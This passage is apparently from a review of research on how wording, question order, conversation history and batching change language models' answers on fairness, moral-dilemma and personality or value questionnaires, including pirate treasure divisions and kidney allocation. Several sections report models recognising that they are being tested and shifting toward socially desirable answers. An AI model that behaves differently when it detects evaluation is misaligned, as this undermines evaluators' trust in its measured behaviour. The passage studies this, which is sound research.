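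The stability across settings also has exceptions. In T1, Phi-4 accepted every proportional share of treasure but only 27% of proportional shares of disaster relief. Gemini 2.5 Pro normally accepted every share worth at least half the total, but only 37% of them when the prompt described it as a generous person. This description may have led it to reject shares as too large, so a "no" to the direct question need not be a request for a larger share.

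Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" lowered the rate of positive answers across the models, though less in the advanced reasoning models. Asking about the whole "allocation" instead of the participant's "share" also lowered it. Both changes arguably alter what the model is asked to decide. In the worked example, a pirate might accept $53 worth of treasure and still call the division unfair if it gives one person $87 and another $28. No sharp line separates rephrasing a question from asking a different one, which weakens any argument that depends on the distinction.

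### What the models wrote before answering

Han and colleagues also examined reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer. They used another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to identify the main criterion in each of 4,500 traces from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4.

When participants saw only their own bundle, the model relied on proportionality in 75% to 100% of traces. It could hardly use envy-freeness, which requires knowing the other bundles. When all the bundles were visible and the division was not envy-free, the swap question led the model to reason about its own payoff in 65% to 97% of traces. The acceptability question led it to proportionality in 28% to 47% of traces when it knew only its own values, and to envy-freeness in 56% to 95% when it also knew the others' values. If the division was envy-free, the model usually appealed to envy-freeness whichever question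 it was asked.

The criterion the model uses therefore depends on the information it is given as well as on the question. Testing for envy-freeness means comparing bundles by the participant's own valuation, which the model already had in T2. Seeing the other pirates' valuations seems to have prompted this comparison, although the comparison doesn't require those valuations.

One weakness in this evidence is that GPT-OSS-120B's instructions stated which question the model had answered and which standard the division satisfied, so it could have inferred the criterion from those instead of the trace. As a check, Han and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label all the traces again. The two labellers agreed on 77.5% of them, and on the most common criterion in 68 of 75 combinations of model, treatment and type of division. But DeepSeek-R1 got the same extra information, and some of the traces were its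 own. Han and colleagues found that its labels sometimes gave the standard that the division satisfied instead of the one in the reasoning. Labels from someone who sees only the trace would be better evidence that the criterion depends on the question.

### Proposing a division or choosing one

The pirate study gives the model a finished division. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to act as an outside planner and either work out the fairest division or pick it from a menu. They focused mainly on equitability, which means making everyone's payoffs as equal as possible, with each person valuing their own share.

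Equitability can conflict with envy-freeness. In one example, the first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the first good and the second person gets the second, their payoffs are unequal, at 45 and 40, but neither envies the other. If the first person gets the third good and the second person gets the first, both payoffs are 35, but the first person would rather have the second person's good.

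Hosseini and Khanna took most of their problems from an earlier questionnaire study with people and gave each problem to each model 100 times. In one problem, only one division gave everybody the same payoff. About 33% of people proposed it, GPT-4o proposed it once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 never did. When the models instead chose from a menu of the divisions that people had proposed most often, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the equal-payoff division more than 80% of the time.

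These two models could evidently recognise and prefer the equal division, so their failure to propose it was not a rejection. Their written explanations suggest they missed it because they tended to hand out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which rarely produces equal payoffs. Difficulty in finding an equal division can't explain the other two models' behaviour. Across five menus, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose equal divisions less than 2% of the time and Llama 3 less than 1%. Gemini mostly picked the division with the highest total payoff. The models split the same way when Hosseini and Khanna offered menus with much larger inequalities.

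Giving a model a list of answers to choose from makes its task easier, but who writes the list may also affect the result. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) had people and 15 models choose among four responses to a moral dilemma, including a compromise and an option that reframed the problem. Models picked one of those two 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. Human participants did so 60% and 62% of the time. The options written by people and those written by GPT-5 were for different dilemmas, so the difference may not be due to who wrote them.

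Stated values also differ between tasks. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and those they express in longer writing.

### Naming fairness in the instruction

The instruction can change what the model aims for even when the task is always to divide goods. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro divide goods, typically 15 among five people. The models had to return the division without any reasoning.

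The researchers scored each division for efficiency and for fairness. Efficiency is the total value that people receive, as a percentage of the highest possible total. The fairness score measures how close the division comes to envy-freeness up to one item (EF1). It is the largest fraction α for which each person values their own bundle at least α times as much as anyone else's after one item is removed from the other bundle. When simply told to divide the goods "fairly", the models averaged 92% to 94% for efficiency but only 17% to 36% for fairness. A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values scored 86% for efficiency and 100% for fairness.

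Cookson and colleagues then tried two other instructions. One defined EF1 and called it a fairness criterion. This made the divisions fairer, but fairness still declined as the researchers increased the conflict between EF1 and efficiency by making some people value everything more highly than others did. The other presented the same condition as a purely mathematical problem, with no mention of fairness or allocating goods. GPT-4o's and Gemini's fairness scores then stayed steady as the conflict grew, but Claude continued to favour efficiency.

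Cookson and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a model to follow a particular criterion should state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fairness", because the model otherwise mixes in its own notions. The experiment supports stating the criterion mathematically for two of the three models. It cannot isolate the effect of the word "fairness", because the mathematical version also removed the whole setting.

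They also changed how the prompt listed people's valuations, while keeping the numbers the same. It gave either one line per person, with that person's value for every object, or one line per object, with everyone's value for it. With one line per object, Claude and Gemini produced slightly more efficient divisions. The paper's introduction reports that the two models also became a bit fairer, but its results section reports that they became less fair.

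Cookson and colleagues suggest that listing everyone's values for an object together makes it easier to give the object to whoever values it most. If so, the layout changed how easily the models could reach an efficient division, and a researcher who saw only the outcome might mistake this for a change in what the models value. Replacing the people and objects with siblings and heirlooms, or with corporate teams and machines, made little difference, which fits the broad stability that Han and colleagues found.

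### Judging a division alone or beside another

People's judgements also depend on whether they see one division or several. *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, 1992) found that people who judge a single outcome care a lot about how their payoff compares with the other person's. When they choose between outcomes, they care more about their own payoff and less about the comparison.

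*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot. One settlement gave the participant 600 dollars and the neighbour 800, and another gave each of them 500. When participants saw both settlements together, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but 71% rated the equal one higher when they rated each separately.

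Hsee and colleagues explain such reversals by how easily people can evaluate each feature on its own. People who see only one settlement can't easily judge whether 600 dollars is good, because they have nothing to compare it with, but they can see that the neighbour is getting more. When they see the two settlements side by side, the extra 100 dollars becomes obvious and counts for more.

The dispute experiment also changed the response from a choice to a rating. Another experiment kept the response the same and still produced a reversal. Participants stated the salary they would pay two programmers, one with more experience in an unfamiliar computer language and one with much better grades. On average, they offered the experienced candidate more when they saw the two together (33,200 dollars against 31,200), but offered the candidate with better grades more when they saw the two separately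 (32,700 against 26,800).

Han and colleagues' comparison of T1 with T2 is a partial counterpart for language models. Both ask the same acceptability question, but only T2 shows the other pirates' bundles. For proportional, PROP1 and maximin-share divisions, showing these bundles raised Phi-4's acceptance rate from 36% to 69% and lowered GPT-5.6-Terra's from 33% to 19%. The human rate changed little, from 80% to 86%. Han and colleagues attribute the drop in the advanced reasoning models to proportional shares looking worse when a better bundle is visible. The comparison differs from the 1992 experiment because participants see other people's bundles within one division and never compare two possible divisions.

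Research on other tasks separates the two modes more clearly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a model grading responses one at a time used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. In the hiring experiment by Khan and colleagues, separate ratings similarly made the contrast between cover letters harder to see. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), models scored 81.4% on a decision benchmark when they saw all the options together and 76.2% when they scored each option in isolation. Scoring in isolation did especially badly on questions that require comparison, such as those with "none of the above" as an option. The gap can be counted as error because the benchmark has correct answers, but when a fairness judgement changes between the two modes, there is no answer key to show which version is better.

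Many studies fall between the two modes. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options one after another may remember an earlier option and compare the next one with it. The pirate questions allow the same comparison because they are asked ten to a session.

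## Asking in sequence: how earlier questions and answers change later ones

When a model answers ten pirate questions in one conversation, its verdict on the seventh share may depend on the six before it. This carryover can happen in several ways, which don't all shift the answer in the same direction.

### Four ways a history can act

Suppose a model has accepted a share of 73 dollars out of 236, and its "yes" is still in the context when it judges a share of 58 dollars out of 241. If it gives the same answer because it treats the two cases as similar, the cause is consistency. Consistency depends on the cases being alike, so the earlier "yes" should have little effect on how the model judges a share of 10 dollars.

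Contrast has the opposite effect. An offer of 58 dollars looks small after one of 73, so the model is more likely to reject it than if that offer had come alone. This depends more on the earlier question than on the model's answer to it, since the 73 dollars would be in the context even if the model had rejected them.

An earlier question can also make a topic salient. If a researcher asks whether it is unfair to judge patients by their habits and then asks who should get a kidney, unfairness is already in the context when the model chooses.

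Finally, a model can fall into repeating the same answer. Language models continue text in the most predictable way, so after nine "yes" replies, the most predictable tenth may be another "yes". Unlike consistency, this repetition could carry over even to the share worth 10 dollars.

A difference between isolated and sequential answers doesn't show which of these caused it. Two of them can also cancel each other out, for example if consistency makes the system more likely to accept the 58 dollars and contrast makes it more likely to reject it.

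### Order effects in people

Psychologists have studied carryover in moral judgement mostly with trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the Switch version, the participant can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the Push version, the participant can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. As *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* describes, adults typically accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, although both acts sacrifice one person to save five. An order effect occurs when people's judgement of a scenario depends on the order in which they read the set.

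Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether training in philosophy protects against order effects. They compared professional philosophers with two other groups, using scenarios about intended and merely foreseen harm, acts and omissions, and moral luck. The effects were of similar size in all three groups. The order of the scenarios also substantially influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Order therefore affected statements of principle, which resemble stated values, as well as verdicts on particular cases.

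Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) later studied philosophers who might be expected to resist order effects. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports that the effects were no smaller among those who said they had a stable opinion on the issue before the experiment, or who claimed expertise on it.

Order effects don't always appear. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that order changed people's responses when all the problems involved a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two series with different dilemmas. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* reports no order effect for two trolley problems separated by a non-moral item, but this result alone can't show that the item was the reason.

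One explanation for order effects is the transfer effect, in which one scenario brings a principle to mind and people then apply it to the next. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell go further and treat order effects as evidence that people revise their moral opinions to make them consistent. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* points out that their evidence for this general claim consists of three papers, all on order effects. Contrast and salience can also produce order effects, so an order effect alone doesn't establish that a person or a language model reasoned about consistency.

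### Who should get the kidney?

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) contains the most extensive comparison of sequential and isolated answers. It adapts a study of people's judgements about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B has smoked, drunk heavily, abused drugs or eaten badly. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that holds Patient B responsible also gives Patient B a lower claim to the kidney.

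One set of eight scenarios pairs each of the four behaviours with Patient B either stopping or continuing it after the diagnosis. Each scenario states that Patient A received the kidney because of Patient B's behaviour. The model rates from 1 to 5 whether Patient B is responsible for the behaviour, for the organ failure and for not being selected.

The other set has 18 scenarios, which combine three of the behaviours with six versions of what the patients knew about the risk. In each one, the model first chooses Patient A, Patient B or "Decide Randomly". It then rates four statements from 1 to 7, including one that it "would be unfair for the doctor to decide" on the basis of Patient B's behaviour.

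The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of them with and without reasoning, which made 19 configurations. Each configuration went through each set in ten sessions at a temperature of 1, with the history kept throughout each session.

The models rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour almost exactly as people had (4.43 against 4.42). But the models chose to allocate the kidney at random 83% of the time, compared with about 29% for people. About 68% of people gave it to Patient A and 3% gave it to Patient B. The models also agreed more strongly than people that deciding on the basis of behaviour would be unfair (5.6 against 3.9).

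The models were far more sensitive than people to what Patient B could have known. When the patient had no access to information about the risk, the models' average rating of responsibility for the behaviour fell from 6.38 to 3.87 on the seven-point scale. The human averages in the three comparable conditions differed by no more than 0.03.

With reasoning turned on, the models gave higher ratings of responsibility for the illness and for losing the kidney, but they also chose random allocation slightly more often. The researchers then examined 450 written explanations from five configurations. In 279 cases, the model had rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose random allocation, and 97% of those explanations acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness. The researchers attribute this to a stable commitment to fair procedure, not to a failure to connect responsibility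 with the allocation.

### The same questions in isolation

To check whether the sessions had produced these results, Hosseini and colleagues reran all 19 configurations with each question in a separate prompt. The prompt contained the full scenario but no other questions, answers or scenarios. Adding the shifts they report to the original averages gives these figures:

| Answer | In a session | Isolated | Humans |
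|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the behaviour (1–5) | 4.43 | 4.04 | 4.42 |
| Responsible for the illness (1–5) | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.94 |
| Responsible for losing the kidney (1–5) | 3.37 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Kidney allocated randomly | 83% | 64% | about 29% |

Individual models changed more than these averages over all the models suggest. The absolute difference between formats in a configuration's rating on a question averaged 0.44 points on the five-point scale and 0.56 on the seven-point scale, or 11% and 9% of each scale's range. Both percentages are close to the spread between countries, 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, that Khan and colleagues used as their benchmark for unstable survey answers.

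On the seven-point questions, the mean signed difference was only −0.04. Some configurations gave higher ratings in isolation and others gave lower ones, so the shifts almost cancelled out.

Hosseini and colleagues made 130 comparisons, each covering one configuration and one rated question, and found a significant difference in 72% of them. If the format had no effect, about 5% should be significant at the 0.05 threshold. They attribute the high figure largely to statistical power, because each cell contained 80 to 240 answers, and even a small difference becomes significant with enough data. Their test also treats the answers as independent, but ratings from the same session share a context, so the test may overstate the evidence. The size of the differences is a better guide than the share that were significant.

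### Could repeat noise explain the differences?

The study reports how often each configuration gave its most common rating across the ten sessions. For the five-point questions, the median ranged from 68% for responsibility for losing the kidney to 84% for responsibility for the behaviour. The study doesn't report a second run in the same format, which would have directly measured how much ratings vary when the format stays the same.

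The lower figure gives a rough minimum for the difference that noise alone would produce. If the other 32% of ratings are one point away from the most common one, and the 80 ratings in each format are independent, the mean absolute difference from noise would be about 0.07. If the eight ratings in a session were so closely correlated that they counted as one, it would be about 0.15. Noise could therefore account for part of the 0.44, but probably not most of it.

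The floor may also vary between answers to the same question. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up, such as losing a raise by crediting a colleague. When they resampled the answer or paraphrased the dilemma, recommendations to deceive flipped much more often than recommendations to be honest. If some answers change this easily, a long history might change them simply because it is extra text. That would fit the shifts in both directions in the kidney study, but it explains the large fall in random allocation less well, because that change has a clear direction.

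### What the isolated run removed

The kidney study describes its main format as a conversation in which the model answers each question in turn. However, its printed prompts ask for all the answers about a scenario in one structured reply. A session therefore appears to have been a series of exchanges, with one prompt and one reply for each scenario. If so, the isolated run removed both the earlier scenarios and the other questions about the same scenario.

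Either could explain why random allocation became less common. In a session, the model would have read the statement about unfairness before choosing who should get the kidney, because both were in the same prompt. This could make fairness salient even in the first scenario. By the 18th scenario, the context would also contain 17 earlier allocation choices. If most of those were "Decide Randomly", the model might continue the pattern.

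The researchers could separate these explanations by looking at the first scenario in each session, which has the accompanying questions but no earlier scenarios. If random allocation were already at 83% there, the likely cause would be the accompanying questions, but if it began near 64% and rose during the session, the likely cause would be the earlier scenarios. They would need to vary which scenario came first, because the scenario also affects the choice. The published comparison combines all positions in the session.

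### Does the main finding survive?

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that their session format "does not create or inflate any of the key patterns". The claim that the format does not create them is well supported. When questions were asked in isolation, models still chose randomly in nearly two-thirds of answers, more than twice the human rate, and still attributed less responsibility to patients who had no access to information.

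The claim about inflating them is hard to reconcile with the 19-point fall in random allocation. The models chose random allocation about 54 percentage points more often than people did in a session and 35 points more often in isolation, so about a third of the gap disappeared. A 19-point drop in the average is what would result if three or four of the 19 configurations went from always choosing random allocation to never choosing it.

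The models chose both Patient A and Patient B more often when the question was asked in isolation. If they had only been penalising Patient B for his behaviour, only Patient A's share should have grown. The increase for Patient B suggests that some isolated answers were less settled, and that the models may favour random allocation less firmly than their answers in the sessions implied.

The near-perfect agreement about responsibility for the behaviour also depends on the format, since the gap between models and people is 0.01 in a session but 0.38 in isolation. For responsibility for losing the kidney, the gap shrinks from 0.19 in a session to 0.04 in isolation. Hosseini and colleagues reply that the session format is the proper comparison because the human participants also answered many questions in a session. That is a good reason to use it when comparing models with people. But someone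 who asks a model once about one pair of patients is using something closer to the isolated format, and should expect results closer to those found in isolation.

### Renaming the random option

Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether the models were attracted to the words "decide randomly". They replaced the name of the third option and kept the rest of the design the same, using nine configurations of five models:

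| Name of the third option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

The three names for the third option that give both patients an equal chance produced similar results. The larger drop in how often models chose that option came when it was called "decline to choose". This name changes the decision, because refusing to choose leaves open how the kidney will be allocated. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the third option every time regardless of its name, while Llama 3.3's choices varied the most with the name.

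The test supports the view that the preference is for an equal chance rather than a particular phrase. But asking the questions separately instead of in one session lowered random allocation by about as much as replacing a random decision with a refusal to choose. This comparison is approximate because the two figures cover different sets of models. The researchers also didn't test the new names in isolation, so it is unknown whether they would matter more without the earlier questions and answers.

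Dickerson and colleagues had earlier found that models rarely chose to flip a coin to decide which patient received a kidney. Their patients differed in ways that people often consider relevant, such as age or number of dependants. Hosseini and colleagues gave both patients the same prospect of recovery and life expectancy, so that they differed only in past behaviour. The contrast suggests that models choose a coin flip when they do not treat any difference between the patients as a legitimate reason to prefer one.

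The kidney study's format check is unusual. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) notes that evaluations tend to use a single set-up and treat the resulting verdict as a property of the model. In the paper's tests on everyday moral conflicts from an internet forum, changing the instructions and the form of the answer flipped more verdicts than changing how the story was told.

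### How alike are the answers within a session?

Researchers who have only sequential answers can still look for some kinds of carryover. Consistency and settled patterns should make answers from the same session more alike than answers from different sessions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this as the share of the total variance that lies between sessions:

ICC = σ²(session) / [σ²(session) + σ²(scenario) + σ²(residual)]

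An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0 means that knowing which session an answer came from doesn't help to predict it, while an ICC of 1 means that all the variation is between sessions. This use of the ICC compares sessions within one format, unlike the absolute-agreement form, which can compare scores from two formats.

Han and colleagues calculated the ICC for their pirate questions, with a statistical model that allowed both participants and scenarios to differ in how often they produced a positive answer. For humans, it ranged from 0.028 to 0.293 across the five treatments. For most language models, it was near zero in every treatment. The exceptions were:

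| Model | Treatment | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-70B | T2 | 0.558 |
| DeepSeek-70B | T4 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | T5 | 0.452 |
| Phi-4-14B | T2 | 0.294 |
| Phi-4-14B | T4 | 0.296 |

T2 and T4 are the treatments that show all four bundles and ask whether the share is acceptable.

These ICCs can be roughly converted into acceptance rates by using the conventional residual variance for yes-or-no answers, π²/3 (about 3.29), and ignoring the variance between scenarios. If an average session would accept a given share half the time, then with an ICC of 0.621, a session one standard deviation more lenient would accept it 91% of the time, and a session one standard deviation stricter would accept it 9% of the time. With an ICC of 0.293, the highest human value, the rates would be 76% and 24%. With an ICC of 0.028, they would be 58% and 42%.

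The same ICC has different causes in people and in models. Some people are more easily satisfied than others and remain so through all ten questions. But the 150 simulated participants all start from the same parameters, and DeepSeek-70B ran at a temperature of zero, so its sessions could differ only because of the questions, their order and the answers that followed. Its high ICC suggests carryover, perhaps because an early verdict set the pattern for later ones. Part of it may also reflect sessions that happened to contain more generous divisions, since 30 participants per treatment are too few to separate this effect clearly from carryover.

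Han and colleagues interpret the low ICC values as a sign that conversational history produced little systematic consistency in most models. This is reasonable, but a low ICC doesn't rule out other kinds of carryover.

Suppose a model accepts a certain kind of share 40% of the time in isolation and 60% of the time in every session. The history has raised acceptance by 20 points, but because the rise is the same in every session, the variance between sessions is zero, and so is the ICC. Detecting the shift requires isolated answers to the same questions. Han and colleagues kept the history in all their sessions and had no isolated condition, so their data can't show whether their models shifted in this way.

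A contrast effect, in which a generous share makes the next one look worse, can also go undetected. It makes neighbouring answers less alike than they would be by chance. Because a variance can't be negative, the estimated variance between sessions can be zero even when the effect is strong.

### Changing the order of the questions

Shuffling the questions is another way to detect carryover, because it keeps the format the same and changes only what comes before each question. Few direct tests have yet done this with value or moral questions. The closest is *CAPE* (2025), which asked questions about five personality traits and kept the earlier answers in the conversation. It compared a random order, one that grouped the questions by trait, and one that rotated through the traits.

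GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo gave similar personality profiles in all three question orders, as people had in an earlier study. The profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed significantly, especially when the questions were grouped by trait. This may be because grouping puts each question right after several similar ones, where a tendency to match earlier answers would have the most effect. The result doesn't prove that explanation, and all four models are now old.

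A test of order effects also needs to measure how much answers vary when the order stays the same. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports such a measure for a survey of media use, with all the questions in a single prompt. A Gemini model answered for 1,144 simulated people three times in the original order, and then in random order. Random order significantly shifted the results for five items. On those items, the original-order runs differed from one another by at most 2.8 percentage points. Four of the shifts were larger than that, but the fifth was no larger than the differences between the repeated runs, so it is weaker evidence of an order effect.

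Studies of moral choices more often vary the order of two options within one question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents each pair of wrongful acts in both orders and asks which is worse. This controls for a preference for the first or second position, but it doesn't test whether earlier questions and answers affect later ones. According to the paper, it is unsettled whether models are more sensitive than people to morally irrelevant features of a question.

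### When the earlier conversation is about something else

Earlier conversation can affect an AI system's later answers even when it is about a different subject. In 2024, Kovač and colleagues tested this by asking each question about values separately, after a short conversation about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess.

When the models played no character, some ranked their values fairly consistently across topics and others did not. The average correlation between topics was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, 0.73 for Qwen-72B, 0.47 for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B and 0.17 for its base version, which had no further training for conversation. Every model with such training was more consistent than its base version.

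For comparison, Kovač and colleagues used two studies that followed people for years. The correlation between how a person ranked their values at two ages was 0.66 for ages 10 and 12, and 0.59 for ages 20 and 28. This comparison favours the models, since years of growing up should change a person more than a few messages about chess should change a model. A model that scores below the human figures is therefore clearly unstable, but scoring above them does not show that a model is as stable as a person.

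Kovač and colleagues had Mixtral play characters from Tolkien's novels and extended the conversations from 3 messages to 43. The ranking of the characters on each value became much less stable, with the correlation falling from 0.42 to about 0.16, but the ranking of values within each character remained as stable as before.

These results are compatible because the characters were becoming more alike. If Gandalf and a villain both drift towards the same profile, each can keep a steady order of values from topic to topic. But the differences between them shrink, so small variations can change which of them scores higher on a given value. Kovač and colleagues confirmed that the profiles converged. They suspect that the training of these models favoured behaving like a typical assistant.

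*Stable Personas* (2026) later found a different form of drift. Models played assigned personas of varying intensity in long conversations, and were measured by their own questionnaire answers and by observers' ratings. Between the 6th and the 18th turn, the average self-report changed by no more than 0.20 points. Observers' ratings of the most intense personas, however, fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona, as the models acted the part less. A model's answers to a repeated questionnaire may therefore stay steady while its behaviour changes, particularly if its earlier answers are still in the context for it to repeat.

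People's answers to value questions can also shift after a conversation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured people's values before and after they discussed dilemmas with a language model. Their priorities moved towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, mainly because they rated values such as power and achievement higher. When participants later repeated the same sequence of measurements without a language model, their scores didn't differ significantly from the baseline, so answering the questionnaire again doesn't explain the change. These conversations were about value-laden dilemmas, so they are a stronger influence than a chat about chess.

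## Asking everything in a single prompt

In single-round asking, the model receives every question before it answers the first. If the prompt contains all 57 items of the longest PVQ, the model's rating of an item about having a good time may depend on later items about helping others. The model can also recognise the test more easily from 57 items than from one, and it can make its answers consistent because it writes them all in one reply, with the earlier ones in its context. It may also reason less about each question. A reasoning model that writes 2,000 tokens of working before its reply averages about 35 per item, while in 57 separate conversations it could write hundreds for each.

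Kreutner and colleagues cite earlier work in which models classified moral content better when one prompt contained several tasks.

### A personality test in batches of 1 to 20

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many questions a model saw at once. They used a 100-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits, so their results concern personality and not values. They split the test into batches of 1 to 20 items, started a new conversation for each batch, and asked for nothing but a number from 1 to 5 for each item. GPT-4's average scores over 30 trials were:

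| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Size of change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every trait moved in the direction people usually find desirable, a pattern psychologists call social desirability bias. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 88th.

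For the other models, Salecha and colleagues compared 1 item per prompt with 10. GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, GPT-3.5 by 0.48 and Llama 2 by 0.18. They conclude that larger and more recent models show more of the bias, although Claude 3 Haiku, at 0.29, shifted less than the older GPT-3.5.

They attribute the shift to the models recognising the test. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. They then told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Even with a single question in the prompt, this made its answers more desirable by roughly as much as showing it five questions without telling it. This is their best evidence for recognition, because a single question gives the model no other items to compare it with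 and no other answers to match, but it doesn't show that recognition accounts for the whole shift at 20 items.

A tendency to agree with statements could also raise most of these scores. To test this, Salecha and colleagues wrote one version of the survey with every item reversed and another with none reversed. The shift was 0.37 points with the reversed items and 0.76 with the unreversed ones. If the effects of agreement and desirability add up, averaging the two shifts cancels out the effect of agreement and leaves a shift of about 0.57 points. Shuffling the items, paraphrasing them and changing the temperature made little difference.

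The single-item scores all lie between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the scale's midpoint of 3. GPT-4 may have given neutral answers when it saw only one statement, and described a definite character when it saw a larger batch. If so, the single-item scores are a poor baseline for measuring bias.

Salecha and colleagues expect similar effects with other tests as well known as the Big Five, and suspect that they may be absent from tests that are less common or whose answers are less open to social judgement. The PVQ is well known, and many people would rather seem helpful than power-seeking. If a model raised benevolence and lowered power for this reason, subtracting its average score would not remove the distortion, because the order of the values would have changed.

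### Health questionnaires on later models

A similar comparison exists for four OpenAI models released in 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, asked them to answer as a random member of the public. The questionnaires covered anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. Each model completed each questionnaire 100 times with every item in a separate prompt, and 100 times with all the items together. On the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, the average scores were:

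| Model | Items alone | Items together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| o1-mini | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| o1 | 13.5 | 11.2 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers became significantly more desirable when the items appeared together. Both exceptions were on alcohol use, where GPT-4o hardly changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. The two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, shifted more than the others on alcohol, but o1 shifted the least on the depression and anxiety questionnaires. Reasoning before answering therefore didn't have a uniform effect.

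Whether this is a bias depends on which answers are the baseline. The general population scores about 3 on the depression questionnaire, so the models came closer to real people when all the items were in one prompt. All 14 significant shifts towards desirable answers also brought the models closer to the population averages. O'Malley uses these averages only as rough reference points, because the human samples don't match the models' instructions, but a score of 17 is still strange for a random member of the public.

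The high scores may come from answering each symptom separately. An answer of 1.5 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3 looks moderate for one symptom, but across nine symptoms it adds up to 13.5 to 17. A model that sees all nine together can give a more plausible combination. That would produce the same shift as social desirability, even if the model were not adjusting its answers to look better.

O'Malley accepts that the experiment can't separate the effect of the model recognising the test from other effects of the longer prompt. For example, seeing the full questionnaire might lead a model to write in a more clinical style. The mix of positive and negative items might also pull answers towards the middle of the scale, although the alcohol results don't fit that explanation.

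### Recognising a test from one item

Putting each item in its own prompt may no longer hide what the item measures. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, gave 21 models single items from four questionnaires, including the 40-item PVQ, and asked them to match each item to one entry on a list of everything its questionnaire measures.

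They scored the matches with the F1 measure. For each trait or value, precision is the share of the items the model assigned to it that belong there, and recall is the share of the items belonging there that the model found. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

averaged over all the traits or values in the questionnaire. Random guessing among five traits would score about 0.2. The 21 models averaged 0.94, and GPT-5 scored 1.00.

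A high score doesn't require memory of the questionnaire. "It is important to her to have a good time" fits hedonism better than security, so a reader who had never seen the PVQ could match it to the right value. Other tests by Han, Song and colleagues come closer to measuring memory. When the models had to write out an item from its number and the questionnaire's name, their text was on average no more similar to the real item than a general definition of the trait was (0.31 against 0.32). They filled in an item's missing keyword correctly 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

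The models could also produce a requested score. When told to aim for the lowest, middle or highest score on an item, they missed by an average of 0.45 points, and GPT-5 missed by 0.10. Random answers would miss by 1.73 points on a five-point scale and 2.17 on a six-point one. This shows that models can adjust their answers to a target when told to, but not that they do so in an ordinary test.

If recent models recognise a test from one item, the difference between asking one item and asking twenty should shrink, because recognition would affect the answers in both formats. Asking items separately would then give consistent but still biased results. But the matching task gave models the list of traits, and a model that gets a single item without the list may treat it as an ordinary question.

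### A value questionnaire in one message

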